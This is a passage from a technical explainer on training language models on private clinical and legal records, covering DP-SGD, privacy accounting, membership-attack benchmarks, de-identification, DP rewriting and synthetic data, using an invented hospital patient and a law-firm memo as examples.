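| 2 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.54 | (0.5, 0.2) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.67 | (0.3, 0.6) |
| 4 | (−0.2, 0.4) | 0.45 | (−0.2, 0.4) |

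*Clipping in one step of DP-SGD.*

The clipped gradients add up to (1.2, 2.0). If the random noise is (0.8, −1.2), the noisy sum is (2.0, 0.8), and dividing by four gives (0.5, 0.2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the two weights fall by 0.05 and 0.02. Without noise they would have fallen by 0.03 and 0.05, so the noise has reversed which weight changes more. Clipping also removes four fifths of Note 1's influence, even though it may be the only note about a rare disease, which would explain its large gradient.

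Computing a separate gradient for each note takes extra memory and time. Ghost clipping avoids storing all of these gradients, and LoRA makes each one much smaller because DP-SGD then needs gradients only for the matrices A and B. With a learned prefix, DP-SGD needs them only for the prefix vectors.

### Accounting for many steps

Every training step reveals a little more about the notes. The simplest accounting rule adds up the ε of all the steps, but over thousands of steps the total becomes too large to be useful. Modern accountants (the programs that track the privacy loss) compute a tighter total. Many use Rényi DP, which measures how much the outputs differ with and without a record, adds that quantity across steps and converts the sum to an ε only at the end. Modern accountants also factor in the random choice of batches, which lowers the total because a note that is absent from a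 batch cannot affect that step.

The developer chooses ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and the software calculates the required σ. The ε covers only the uses of the data included in that calculation. If the hospital trains 20 models on its notes to find the best learning rate and counts only the last, the stated ε is too low. The hospital can avoid this by testing settings on public text.

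### Why large batches help

If the batch in the example had 400 notes in the same proportions, the clipped sum would grow to (120, 200) while the noise stayed at (0.8, −1.2). The average would then be (0.302, 0.497), almost exactly the noiseless value.

A larger batch includes each note more often, which requires a larger σ for the same ε. According to *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), σ rises slowly with batch size when σ is about 1 or less and training makes few passes through the data, so the noise in the average gradient falls almost in inverse proportion to batch size. In that study's language-modelling runs, the best batch sizes were those where the length of the noise vector was 0.7 to 2.4 times the clipping threshold.

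Larger batches help only up to a point, because they mean fewer updates per pass through the data. *Lap2* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on an image task fell slowly as batches grew. With 10,000 notes, batches of 1,000 and three passes, the hospital gets only 30 updates. It can add passes, but each one uses more of the privacy budget, the total ε it will accept.

### Whether to train fewer weights

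A common argument for combining DP with LoRA is that training fewer weights adds less noise. DP-SGD adds noise to every trained weight, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of trained weights, while the length of a clipped gradient never exceeds C. The noise vector has a length of about 4,096 σC for the matrix of 16.8 million numbers described earlier, and about 362 σC for its LoRA addition of 131,072 numbers.

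However, that calculation leaves out what the model can still learn. Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, bound the effect of one noisy step roughly like this:

expected loss after ≤ loss before − η × signal + ½βη² × (‖g‖² + dσ²C²)

Here η is the learning rate, g is the clipped gradient of the trained weights, and β limits how sharply the loss can curve. The signal term measures how well the update points towards lower loss. Training fewer weights shrinks the noise term dσ²C², but it can shrink the signal term too. The bound also assumes the sharpest possible curvature in every direction, so it greatly overstates the harm from noise in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

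Experimental results differ on which effect is larger. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, RoBERTa-Large and OPT-350M, on four text-classification tasks with 1,024 training records. At ε = 1, full fine-tuning averaged 73.0% accuracy on RoBERTa-Large, compared with 71.3% for LoRA. On OPT-350M, full fine-tuning averaged 59.9% and LoRA 56.2%. At ε = 10, LoRA was slightly ahead on RoBERTa-Large but 7 points behind on OPT-350M.

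Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, found the opposite with RoBERTa-base at ε = 4. LoRA reached 88.8% on a sentiment task, while full fine-tuning reached 75.9%. But they used the same learning rate for both, and a rate that suits LoRA is often too high for full fine-tuning. Their fully tuned model scored 33.5% on a task with three possible answers, about what guessing would give. So memory and cost are good reasons for the hospital to use LoRA with DP, but it should not assume better accuracy.

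### Choosing where to put the noise

Both of these 2026 papers propose a more selective approach. DP-SelFT trains only the layers that tolerate noisy updates best, which it identifies without repeatedly consulting the private records:

1. A commercial language model writes many candidate texts from a general description of the task.
2. Each private record votes for the candidate most similar to it. The data holder adds noise to the vote counts and keeps the most popular candidates, with labels chosen in the same way. This uses a small part of the budget, ε = 0.3 by default.
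3. For each set of layers under consideration, the method trains a temporary model on these synthetic examples. It disturbs every update in the most damaging direction, by about as much as the real noise would.
4. The set with the best accuracy goes on to DP training with the real records.

The worst-case disturbance in step 3 matters a great deal. On one task at ε = 1, it gave 77.0% accuracy, compared with 67.0% when layers were chosen after clean temporary training, 67.1% with random noise, and 76.3% when every layer was trained. On average over the four tasks, the method beat the best alternative by 0.4 to 2.4 points, depending on the model and ε.

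The set-up includes 300 "non-DP pre-fine-tuning steps", and the stated guarantee fails if those steps use private records. The data used in them needs checking before anyone adopts the set-up.

Zheng and colleagues restrict the updates to a small set of directions. They record the weights at intervals during a short training run and extract the 32 or 64 directions that account for most of the movement. In the main run, they reduce each gradient to its components along those directions, clip it, add noise to those few numbers and convert the result back into changes to all the weights. At ε = 4, their method scored 93.2% on a sentiment task, close to the 95.1% of ordinary fine-tuning.

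The weak point is the source of the directions, because a preliminary run on private records also has to be private. With ε = 3 for that run and ε = 1 for the main one, the score fell to 78.9% on the sentiment task and from 86.8% to 35.8% on the three-answer task. Directions taken from a related dataset, which could be public, gave 90.1% on the sentiment task. That figure is more realistic for a hospital with similar public text, but it is only slightly better than the 88.8% for LoRA with DP.

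*Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that adjusts the clipping threshold and noise of each LoRA adapter during training, and reports 5.6% higher utility on average than seven alternatives. The evidence for DP-SelFT and the fixed directions comes from small classifiers, so it does not show that either would help a large model write discharge notes.

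### One note, one patient or one client

The definition of differential privacy compares datasets that differ in one record, and the developer decides what counts as a record. If each note is a record, a patient with several notes gets a weaker guarantee. Under simple group privacy, k notes multiply ε by k, so five notes at ε = 8 give ε = 40. δ also grows, by a factor of more than e^32, which leaves no guarantee. Even at ε = 1, five notes give ε = 5. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of detecting that the notes were in the training data then rises from 2.7% for one note to 99.3% for all five.

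The protected unit is often smaller than a note, because developers join texts together and cut them into pieces of fixed length. With 256-token pieces, a discharge note of 1,500 tokens covers at least six, so a stated ε of 8 becomes at least 48 for the whole note, and more for a patient with several notes.

User-level DP protects each patient rather than each note, so neighbouring datasets differ in all of one patient's notes. The hospital can achieve this by sampling patients instead of notes, combining the gradients of each patient's notes and clipping the combined gradient. This normally requires more noise or fewer steps, since there are fewer patients than notes and each patient's contribution has to fit under one clipping threshold. A less demanding option is to limit the number of notes per patient. With a maximum of two, simple group privacy gives a patient-level ε only twice the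 note-level ε.

A law firm would probably choose the client as its unit of privacy. Neither choice covers facts about a person that appear in somebody else's records, such as a mother's illness in her daughter's notes or a client's name in an opponent's file.

Tests suggest that DP-SGD can prevent extraction even when its formal guarantee is too weak to be useful. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in LoRA training data, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The attacker had the text that preceded each one. With ordinary training, the attacks extracted at least half of the secrets repeated 10 times from two of the four models, and at least half of those repeated 50 times from a third. Clipping without noise raised those thresholds to 20 repetitions for one model and 50 for another.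 With DP-SGD at ε = 5 for each example, the attacks extracted nothing from any model, even at 50 repetitions. Simple group privacy gives ε = 250 for a secret repeated 50 times, so the evidence of protection comes entirely from the tests, and a better attack might extract some secrets.

### What attacks find at different values of epsilon

*Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (Marek, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of fine-tuning Pythia 1B, an open model. Because Pythia's pretraining data is public, the researchers could choose private data that was similar to it (books, computer code and emails) or different from it (chat dialogues with summaries and German Wikipedia). Each unit was a 256-token piece of text.

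Their strongest attack assumes the attacker can train a second model the same way on similar data and use it as a reference. For a hospital, such an attacker could be someone with access to comparable notes.

| Method | Far: no DP | Far: ε = 8 | Far: ε = 0.1 | Near: no DP | Near: ε = 8 | Near: ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prefix | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
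| All weights | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Last layer only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

*Average AUC of the strongest membership attack on Pythia 1B (Marek and colleagues).*

Without DP, the attack separates training texts from others almost perfectly. At ε = 8, it is clearly weaker but still well above chance. An attacker whose only reference is the public Pythia model does much worse at this setting, averaging 0.51 on far data and 0.55 on near data. Most of the measured risk at ε = 8 therefore comes from attackers who can imitate the training run.

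LoRA has the best overall record. In runs of similar quality on the code data at ε = 8, the attack scored 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. It is unclear how vulnerable learned prefixes are to extraction, because the paper calls them the most vulnerable method in its results and the least vulnerable in its discussion.

Marek and colleagues conclude that data closer to the pretraining text leaks more. At ε = 8, leakage averages 0.78 for closer data and 0.73 for more distant data, but the learned prefix accounts for most of the difference, and the pattern reverses when the last layer is tuned. Book passages in Pythia's pretraining data leaked about as much as passages from the same source outside that data, so exact overlap is not the cause.

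The training curves suggest a likelier explanation. The model's loss on near data fell by at most 0.015, yet the attack kept improving. Pythia had already learned how such texts are written, so what it still learned was probably specific to the individual texts. When a model learns German, by contrast, its predictions improve for all German text, which makes the effect of any one article harder to detect. For the hospital, a base model trained on public clinical text will write better notes, but attackers may find it easier to tell which notes it was tuned on.

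At ε = 0.1, full fine-tuning reached an AUC of 0.80 on the code data, although a valid guarantee with negligible δ caps the AUC for a single record at 0.525. Pieces of the same document may have reinforced one another, in which case the privacy unit was too small. The two groups of texts may also have differed in ways unrelated to training, the reference model may have trained on some of the outside texts, or the privacy calculation may contain an error. Marek and colleagues recommend ε below 0.1 for practical protection, but scores that exceed the theoretical maximum are weak support for such a strict rule.

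The benchmark also tested whether the tuned models could still reproduce 505 passages that a larger Pythia model is known to have memorized in pretraining. With most methods, the number reproduced often stayed above 460, but it fell to about 430 with a learned prefix at ε = 0.1. The DP guarantee applies only to the records used in fine-tuning, so if a patient's details were already in the pretraining data, for instance after a leak, a hospital's DP fine-tuning does not remove them.

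### A medical chatbot with three private stages

*PrivMedChat* (Bhujel, 2026) applies DP to a longer training process, which starts from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct and uses de-identified doctor-patient conversations. The first stage is supervised fine-tuning. The second trains a reward model to score physicians' replies higher than replies that a language model wrote in the role of a non-expert. The third trains the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores higher. All three stages train LoRA matrices with DP-SGD.

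| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy | Correct when the answer is "yes" | Correct when the answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 37.34 | 55.4% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 19.95 | 64.2% | 83.3% | 52.6% |
| First stage only, with DP | 24.34–25.27 | 53.4–55.4% | 88.4–97.5% | 4.6–12.1% |
| All three stages, with DP | 24.46–25.27 | 53.6–55.2% | 88.0–97.1% | 4.6–12.7% |

*Perplexity on physicians' replies, and accuracy on 500 biomedical questions (Bhujel). The ranges cover stated ε values of 1, 3, 5 and 7.*

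Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The DP models achieved 69% to 75% of the improvement from fine-tuning without DP. The value of ε made little difference, perhaps because the noise also changed little. In the first stage, σ fell only from 0.56 at ε = 1 to 0.38 at ε = 7.

DP fine-tuning did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the biomedical questions in a way that perplexity does not show. The untuned model answered "yes" to nearly every question and was right 55% of the time, because "yes" was the most common correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning largely corrected this bias, but DP fine-tuning did not. Bhujel describes the bias as a side effect of DP noise, but the untuned model already had it, so the noise more likely prevented fine-tuning from correcting it.

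The privacy tests provide little evidence that DP helped in this case. Six membership attacks scored between 0.51 and 0.56 against the DP models and no higher than 0.55 against the models fine-tuned without DP. No model in either group reproduced any of the 25 planted secrets. The case for DP therefore depends on its formal guarantee, and the accounting behind that guarantee has problems.

The paper describes the third-stage prompts both as public or synthetic text with no patient information and as prompts taken from the private conversations. The privacy accounting follows the second description, since it lists 25,968 examples for that stage with their own noise and ε. But it gives each of the three stages the full ε that the paper calls the total. By the paper's own rule of adding the stages together, models labelled ε = 1, 3, 5 and 7 have totals of 3, 9, 15 and 21. A tighter calculation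 might lower these figures somewhat. The comparison with models that went through only the first stage is therefore not at equal privacy, although the paper presents it that way. The guarantee is also per training example. Bhujel defines user-level DP in an appendix but does not apply it, so a patient with several conversations has even less protection.

### Facts that the noise removes

A model with low perplexity can still get facts wrong. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J with LoRA on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles about AI topics, most of which did not exist when GPT-J was trained. The tuned models then wrote articles from the titles, and a program checked each claim against the original article.

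On the AI topics, 32.9% of the untuned model's claims were correct. Fine-tuning raised this to 37.7% without DP and 33.8% at ε = 16, but at ε = 8 it was 31.6%. DP therefore removed most or all of the small gain, and the models made false statements where they lacked knowledge. On science topics, the DP models often had lower perplexity than the model fine-tuned without DP, although their articles were less accurate on average. Knowledge from pretraining was not noticeably damaged.

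In a further experiment, a DP model learned only facts that recurred several times in the training data, and models trained under stricter privacy budgets failed to learn even much more frequent ones. This is close to the purpose of DP, which is that a detail in one note should leave little trace. A hospital can still expect the model to learn the format and common phrasing of its notes. Local facts, such as which clinic handles which referral, are better put in the prompt.

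### DP from the start of pretraining

Training the base model with DP protects the pretraining data, which private fine-tuning does not. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model from Google, the largest open-weight model trained this way at the time of its release. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. It does not extend to a whole document that spans several sequences, or to a sequence that occurs more than once.

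To keep the noise manageable, Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences for 100,000 steps, on 2,048 processors. With the same noise multiplier, a hospital using batches of 500 notes would have about 1,000 times as much noise in each averaged gradient. This is the main reason DP is harder for a single institution than for a large developer. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026) similarly states that noise and clipping often overwhelm the signal in typical DP training, but that the noise becomes relatively small at the batch sizes of large-scale private pretraining.

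The model is still much weaker than a comparable non-private one. It scored 51.8% on a set of easy science questions, compared with 71.3% for the Gemma 3 model of the same size and 51.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. On a trivia test it scored 11.2%, while Gemma 3 scored 39.8%. In return, Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with the openings of about a million training samples, whereas every non-private Gemma model it tested had memorized some.

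VaultGemma was also one of the four models in the test with repeated secrets. Even when Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it without DP, they never recovered half of the secrets at any number of repetitions. This does not make fine-tuning without DP safe, because the pretraining guarantee does not cover records added later. A hospital that wants to protect both the pretraining data and its own records would have to fine-tune VaultGemma with DP as well, and would start from a model with far less medical knowledge than the open-weight models it could otherwise use.

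## Training on de-identified, rewritten or synthetic records

A data holder can change the records and then train on them in the ordinary way, instead of using DP-SGD to limit how much the model learns from each original record. De-identification finds names and other identifiers and replaces them. Rewriting paraphrases the text or replaces some of its words. Synthetic generation produces invented records that resemble the real ones, and the final model trains only on those.

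If the hospital makes these changes on its own machines, it reduces both kinds of exposure, because neither the provider that runs the training nor the users of the finished model have the original notes. The provider and the users can still learn whatever the changed text reveals.

### One note and one memo

| Version | Discharge note | Client memo |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Maria Keller, 47, of 8 Mill Lane, came to St Anne's on 2 May 2026 with severe abdominal pain. She has acute intermittent porphyria and builds church organs. The pain settled on haemin. | Hallam Foods asks whether it can end its contract with Brightwater Dairy after the listeria recall of 9 June 2026. Brightwater blames a valve that Hallam's engineers fitted. We think Brightwater is right, so Hallam should settle. |
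| De-identified | [NAME], 47, of [ADDRESS], came to [HOSPITAL] on [DATE] with severe abdominal pain. She has acute intermittent porphyria and builds church organs. The pain settled on haemin. | [COMPANY A] asks whether it can end its contract with [COMPANY B] after the listeria recall of [DATE]. [COMPANY B] blames a valve that [COMPANY A]'s engineers fitted. We think [COMPANY B] is right, so [COMPANY A] should settle. |
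| Rewritten | A woman in her forties arrived with severe abdominal pain. She has acute intermittent porphyria and works in a skilled craft. Haemin relieved the pain. | A food company wants to leave a supply contract after a contamination scare. The supplier blames equipment that the company's own staff installed. The supplier is right, so the company should settle. |
| Synthetic | A 61-year-old man came in with severe abdominal pain and vomiting. A scan showed gallstones. The pain settled after surgery. | A hotel group asks whether it can end a laundry contract after repeated late deliveries. The laundry blames booking errors. The records support the hotels, so they should give notice. |

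*An invented discharge note and an invented client memo, before and after each change.*

De-identification removes the name, address and dates, but the patient's illness and job can still identify her. Acute intermittent porphyria affects only a few people in a million, and very few of them are likely to build church organs. Anyone who knows Maria Keller and her illness would recognise her and learn that she had been in hospital. The recall in the memo was in the news, so a reader can identify both companies and learn that Hallam's own lawyers think the company is in the wrong.

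The rewritten versions hide the occupation and the recall. They keep the diagnosis because the note is of little use for training without it, but a city of a million people may have only one or two women in their forties with this disease. Brightwater's lawyers would still recognise the dispute. The synthetic versions identify nobody, unless the generator copied them from another patient's or client's records. They also omit the treatment of porphyria and the advice about a recall, which may be what the institution wanted the model to learn.

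### Finding and replacing identifiers

Older de-identification tools use lists of names and patterns such as the format of a telephone number. Later ones use a model trained to label identifiers, and the newest prompt a general language model to mask them. Trained tools can fail badly on notes from hospitals they weren't trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained tool that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary-based tools found 97%.

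The clearest test of the current state of the art used 100 children's cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) compared eight language models with two purpose-built de-identification tools. The tools found 76% and 80% of the identifiers, but the one that found 76% normally also uses a list of each patient's details, which it did not have here. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 96%, and 88% of what it masked was a marked identifier.

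That still leaves 211 missed identifiers, or about two per note. At the same rate, 10,000 notes would contain 21,000. Of the 211, 61 were local terms that no general list includes, such as the hospital's abbreviation "TCH" and the names of its buildings. When the researchers named four such categories in the prompt, the model missed only 13 of the 61. But it also masked more clinical text by mistake, and examples of what to leave alone only partly corrected this.

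The annotators had missed identifiers too. The language models masked 414 items that the annotators had not marked. An expert checked 49 instances and confirmed that all were genuine. Marking the same terms throughout the ten notes with the largest discrepancies raised their total from 1,531 to 1,758 identifiers. A hospital should therefore distrust a recall figure if nobody has audited the reference annotation.

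The researchers ran these models on Amazon's cloud under a business associate agreement, so the cloud provider received the raw notes. An open-weight model on the hospital's own servers would avoid this.

A model trained on records with placeholders in place of identifiers learns to write "[NAME]" in its drafts. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes software that instead inserts realistic substitutes and keeps them consistent across a patient's notes, so that Maria Keller becomes, say, Ruth Adler every time. Realistic substitutes also make a missed real name harder to spot. But because they are consistent, anyone who identifies the patient in one of Ruth Adler's notes has identified her in all of them. *TIDE 2.0* also reports a physician review in which most mistaken detections changed a note's clinical meaning, so masking everything doubtful is not a safe default.

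### What the remaining text reveals

Removing every listed identifier still leaves indirect ones, such as an occupation, a family circumstance or an unusual accident. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) describes a search for them in about 89,000 discharge summaries from three Scottish hospitals. The researchers grouped similar sentences, labelled the groups by topic and read the reports that the risky groups came from. They found that indirect identifiers were rare and depended heavily on context, which makes them hard to catch with a list.

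In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much de-identified notes still reveal about patients. They used a standard tool to de-identify 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients in New York, then trained a small language model to predict facts about each patient from the de-identified text. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It predicted borough with an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.828 on the original notes and 0.586 when it had only the diagnosis.

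The researchers tried to single out individuals by predicting six such facts, looking up the matching patients in the hospital's full patient list and picking one at random. In the most successful setting, they picked the right person 0.34% of the time, about 37 times the rate from always guessing the most common values. An attacker would therefore identify about 34 patients in 10,000, without knowing which guesses were right. This rate may overstate the risk because few attackers have the complete patient list, or understate it because the attack didn't use outside knowledge such as social media posts. An average rate is also a poor guide to the risk for Maria Keller, whose note is far more distinctive than most.

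### Rewriting under differential privacy

A language model can paraphrase a note, but nothing guarantees that it drops the revealing details. DP rewriting offers a guarantee by choosing replacement words at random. In one common scheme, the chance of replacing a word with candidate w is

Pr[w] ∝ exp(ε × score(w) / 2Δ)

where the score measures how well w fits the sentence, and Δ is the width of the range within which the software keeps the scores. A small ε makes all words almost equally likely, and a large one favours good fits. At ε = 25, the best candidate can be up to e^12.5, or about 268,000, times as likely as the worst. The guarantee applies to one word, so the ε values add up over a note. This is local DP, and schemes that add noise to word embeddings give the weaker metric form.

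Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tested both kinds of noise on 102 intensive-care notes containing 107,110 words, of which 0.83% were identifiers. They compared five procedures: masking by a conventional name-recognition model, masking by a language model, word replacement under DP, and each kind of masking followed by word replacement. They then trained classifiers on the changed notes to tell drugs from disorders and to decide whether a drug caused a disorder or was prescribed for it. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of items found with the share of findings that are correct.

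| Training text | Drug or disorder | Relation between them |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Masked by name-recognition model | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Masked by language model | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Word replacement only, best result | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Name-recognition masking, then replacement, best result | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Language-model masking, then replacement, best result | 0.45 | 0.33 |

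*F1 of classifiers trained on the changed Dutch notes. The best results come from ε = 512 or 1,024.*

The researchers recommend masking with a language model first and then adding DP noise. Only this combination leaked fewer than 10% of identifiers, whereas one of the noise methods alone leaked about three quarters of them at high ε. But even at values of ε that give no meaningful privacy guarantee, the combination scored only about half as high as masking alone on both tasks.

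The results also do not show that masking first makes the noisy text more useful. In 16 of the 48 settings with DP noise, the drug-or-disorder score was exactly 0.1854, which suggests that the classifiers gave the same answer for every input. Masking alone was not safe, because the five language models missed 35% to 66% of 879 identifiers by the paper's count. Some of these identifiers may have been masked under the wrong label, since leakage below 10% would otherwise be hard to explain.

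Rewriting only the words that could identify someone is more promising. In *DP-IPI*, Baroud, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 100 discharge summaries with about 6,200 marked indirect identifiers. The annotations and their categories, which include family, appearance, lifestyle, and socioeconomic and criminal history, come from *Beyond De-Identification* (2025). The DP-IPI software replaces only the detected words, using the formula above.

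To measure the risk, the researchers had a language model write a short profile of each patient from the original note, and trained an attack model to link profiles to patients. They then wrote new profiles from the changed notes and checked whether the attack model still linked them to the right patients.

| Version of the notes | Predicting procedures (AUC) | Predicting death in hospital (AUC) | Right patient out of 50 | Right patient out of 500 |
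|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified only | 0.801 | 0.761 | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Every word rewritten, ε = 25 | 0.669 | 0.668 | 26.8% | 10.0% |
| Only indirect identifiers rewritten, ε = 25 | 0.801 | 0.754 | 26.0% | 8.0% |

*Usefulness and re-identification of US intensive-care notes. Random guessing would find the right patient 2% and 0.2% of the time.*

Selective rewriting protected patients as well as rewriting everything, with almost no loss in prediction quality. The attacker in this test starts with a profile drawn from the note under attack, so 99% is a worst case. However, selective rewriting leaves the patient's medical history unchanged, so an attacker who knows that history can still use it. Baroud and colleagues acknowledge that attackers with access to full texts are much harder to stop. The DP guarantee covers only the replaced words, not the note as a whole.

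The detector found 94% of the indirect identifiers in its test set, but nearly two thirds of these were expressions of time. It found only 37% of unusual circumstances, which are often the most revealing, and only a fifth of what it flagged as such was correct. Rewriting can also make the notes false. In an example the researchers invented, it changed a man's 30-year history of smoking a pack of tobacco a day into a 50-month history of alcohol use, but kept the detail that his wife was a librarian at a community college. A model trained on such notes learns the errors, so physicians need to read a sample before the hospital trains on them.

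### Synthetic records from a private generator

The simplest way to make synthetic notes is to show a language model real ones and ask for similar text. This has no formal guarantee, and Tahera and colleagues warn that generators may reproduce unique combinations of attributes, such as porphyria and organ-building. The usual way to get a guarantee has three steps:

1. The hospital fine-tunes a generator on its notes with DP-SGD, putting a label such as the diagnosis codes in front of each note.
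2. It gives the generator labels and samples as many notes as it needs.
3. It trains the final model on the sampled notes without further noise.

The generator's ε also applies to the final model, because nothing after step 1 uses the real notes. The hospital can also inspect the synthetic notes, reuse them for other projects and send them to a provider. If the labels in step 2 come directly from real patients, the privacy calculation has to cover them too.

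Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared this method with direct training. The task was to assign the 50 most common diagnosis codes to discharge summaries, with 44,778 notes for training. The final model always had 1 billion parameters.

| Training method | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real notes with DP-SGD | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 5–10 hours |
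| DP synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 14–15 hours |
| DP synthetic notes, scored by a second DP model | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 38–49 hours |

*F1 for diagnosis codes. Training on real notes without DP gave 0.521 and took 3 hours.*

Synthetic notes did worst overall, and a larger ε did not help. Dufour and Duncan blame the poor quality of the text, but the last row suggests a more likely problem, which is that the notes often did not match the codes given to the generator. In that row, a second DP-trained model scored each synthetic note for every code, and the final model learned from those scores. The result at ε = 6 was much better, even though the two larger models shared the privacy budget and the generator had only half of it.

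Synthetic records can be less useful than real ones even without DP. In a similar coding test in *SynthTextEval* (2025), synthetic notes made without DP were better than those made at ε = 8 but still fell short of real notes. The notes made without DP also reproduced more names and other entities from the originals. *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark that includes clinical and legal text, found that synthetic data rarely match real data even without DP. But *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) reports performance comparable to training on real notes. Its method protects the medical terms separately and then writes each section of a note around them, which suggests that more structure can help.

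It is harder to tell whether synthetic text can teach a model new facts, because most tests use tasks that the model can nearly do already. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with two sets of about 200,000 training records, one describing fictional creatures and the other containing news from after the model's training. Each fact tested appeared in about 200 records or more.

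| What the model trained on | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.1% | 14.1% |
| Real records | 96.4% | 70.4% |
| Synthetic records without DP | 92.5% | 65.5% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 100 | 13.7% | 20.6% |
| Synthetic records, ε = 10 | 3.9% | 5.8% |

*Correct answers from a model with 4 billion parameters, which also served as the generator.*

Synthetic text can preserve facts, but DP removes nearly all of them, even at an ε far too large to guarantee anything. Fine-tuning directly on the real records with DP did about as badly, so the loss happens mainly while the generator trains. DP affected style much less. The synthetic records' overall similarity to the real creature records was 0.83 without DP and 0.73 at ε = 10.

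Like direct DP fine-tuning, training on DP synthetic notes may therefore teach a model layout and phrasing, but not how the hospital treats a rare disease such as porphyria. The hospital also needs real notes to test the model. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports the same need for its own model, which was trained entirely on synthetic notes.

### Private evolution

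Private evolution works with closed models because it only requires sending prompts to a model, whereas training a generator requires access to its weights. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the version for text, which repeats the kind of noisy vote that DP-SelFT uses to choose its synthetic examples. The provider's model writes the first candidates from a general prompt. The hospital then compares embeddings on its own machines and votes for the candidate nearest to each real note. After each vote, the provider's model rephrases the selected candidates, or fills in words the hospital has blanked out, and the hospital votes again.

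One real note changes one count by one vote in each round. Over ten rounds, noise with a standard deviation of about four votes gives roughly ε = 4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. With 10,000 real notes and 1,000 synthetic candidates, each candidate gets ten votes on average. Common kinds of note therefore survive the selection, but the noise hides Maria Keller's single vote. The provider sees only text its own model generated and the hospital's noisy selection from it, so the privacy guarantee holds against the provider as well as later users.

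Private evolution can only select from what the model generates. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of a pizza review, which repeated paraphrasing is unlikely to turn into a review of a Chinese restaurant. Similarly, rephrasing a note about gallstones will not produce one about porphyria. Each extra round also uses more of the privacy budget. Liu and colleagues found that private evolution at ε = 10 did not improve a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the creature questions, which was 1.0% before training and 0.2% after.

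It does better when the model has already been trained on text from the field. In *SynBench* it was often the strongest method under DP, including on Eurlex, a set of European Union legal documents. These documents are public and a general model has probably been trained on many of them, which makes them a more favourable case than a law firm's confidential memos.

### When the law treats a record as anonymous

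HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could be used to identify the patient. Under expert determination, a qualified person concludes and documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient is very small, even with other reasonably available information.

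Occupation and diagnosis are not on the Safe Harbor list, and ages under 90 may stay, so Maria Keller's masked note passes the first part of the test. It probably fails the second part. The US health department's guidance gives a former university president as an example of a patient whose occupation would identify them, and an organ builder with porphyria could be identified in much the same way. The list also ends with a catch-all for any other unique identifying characteristic, which Palacios and colleagues argue covers local building names and hospital abbreviations.

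The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. It treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, considering factors such as cost, time and available technology. Data are pseudonymised, not anonymous, if someone holds separate information that links a code back to a name. In *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025, the EU Court of Justice considered comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, which the Single Resolution Board had sent to the consultancy Deloitte under code numbers. The Court held that pseudonymised data are not automatically personal for everyone, and may not be personal for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the commenters. The comments remained personal data for the Board, which had to tell people about the recipient when it collected them.

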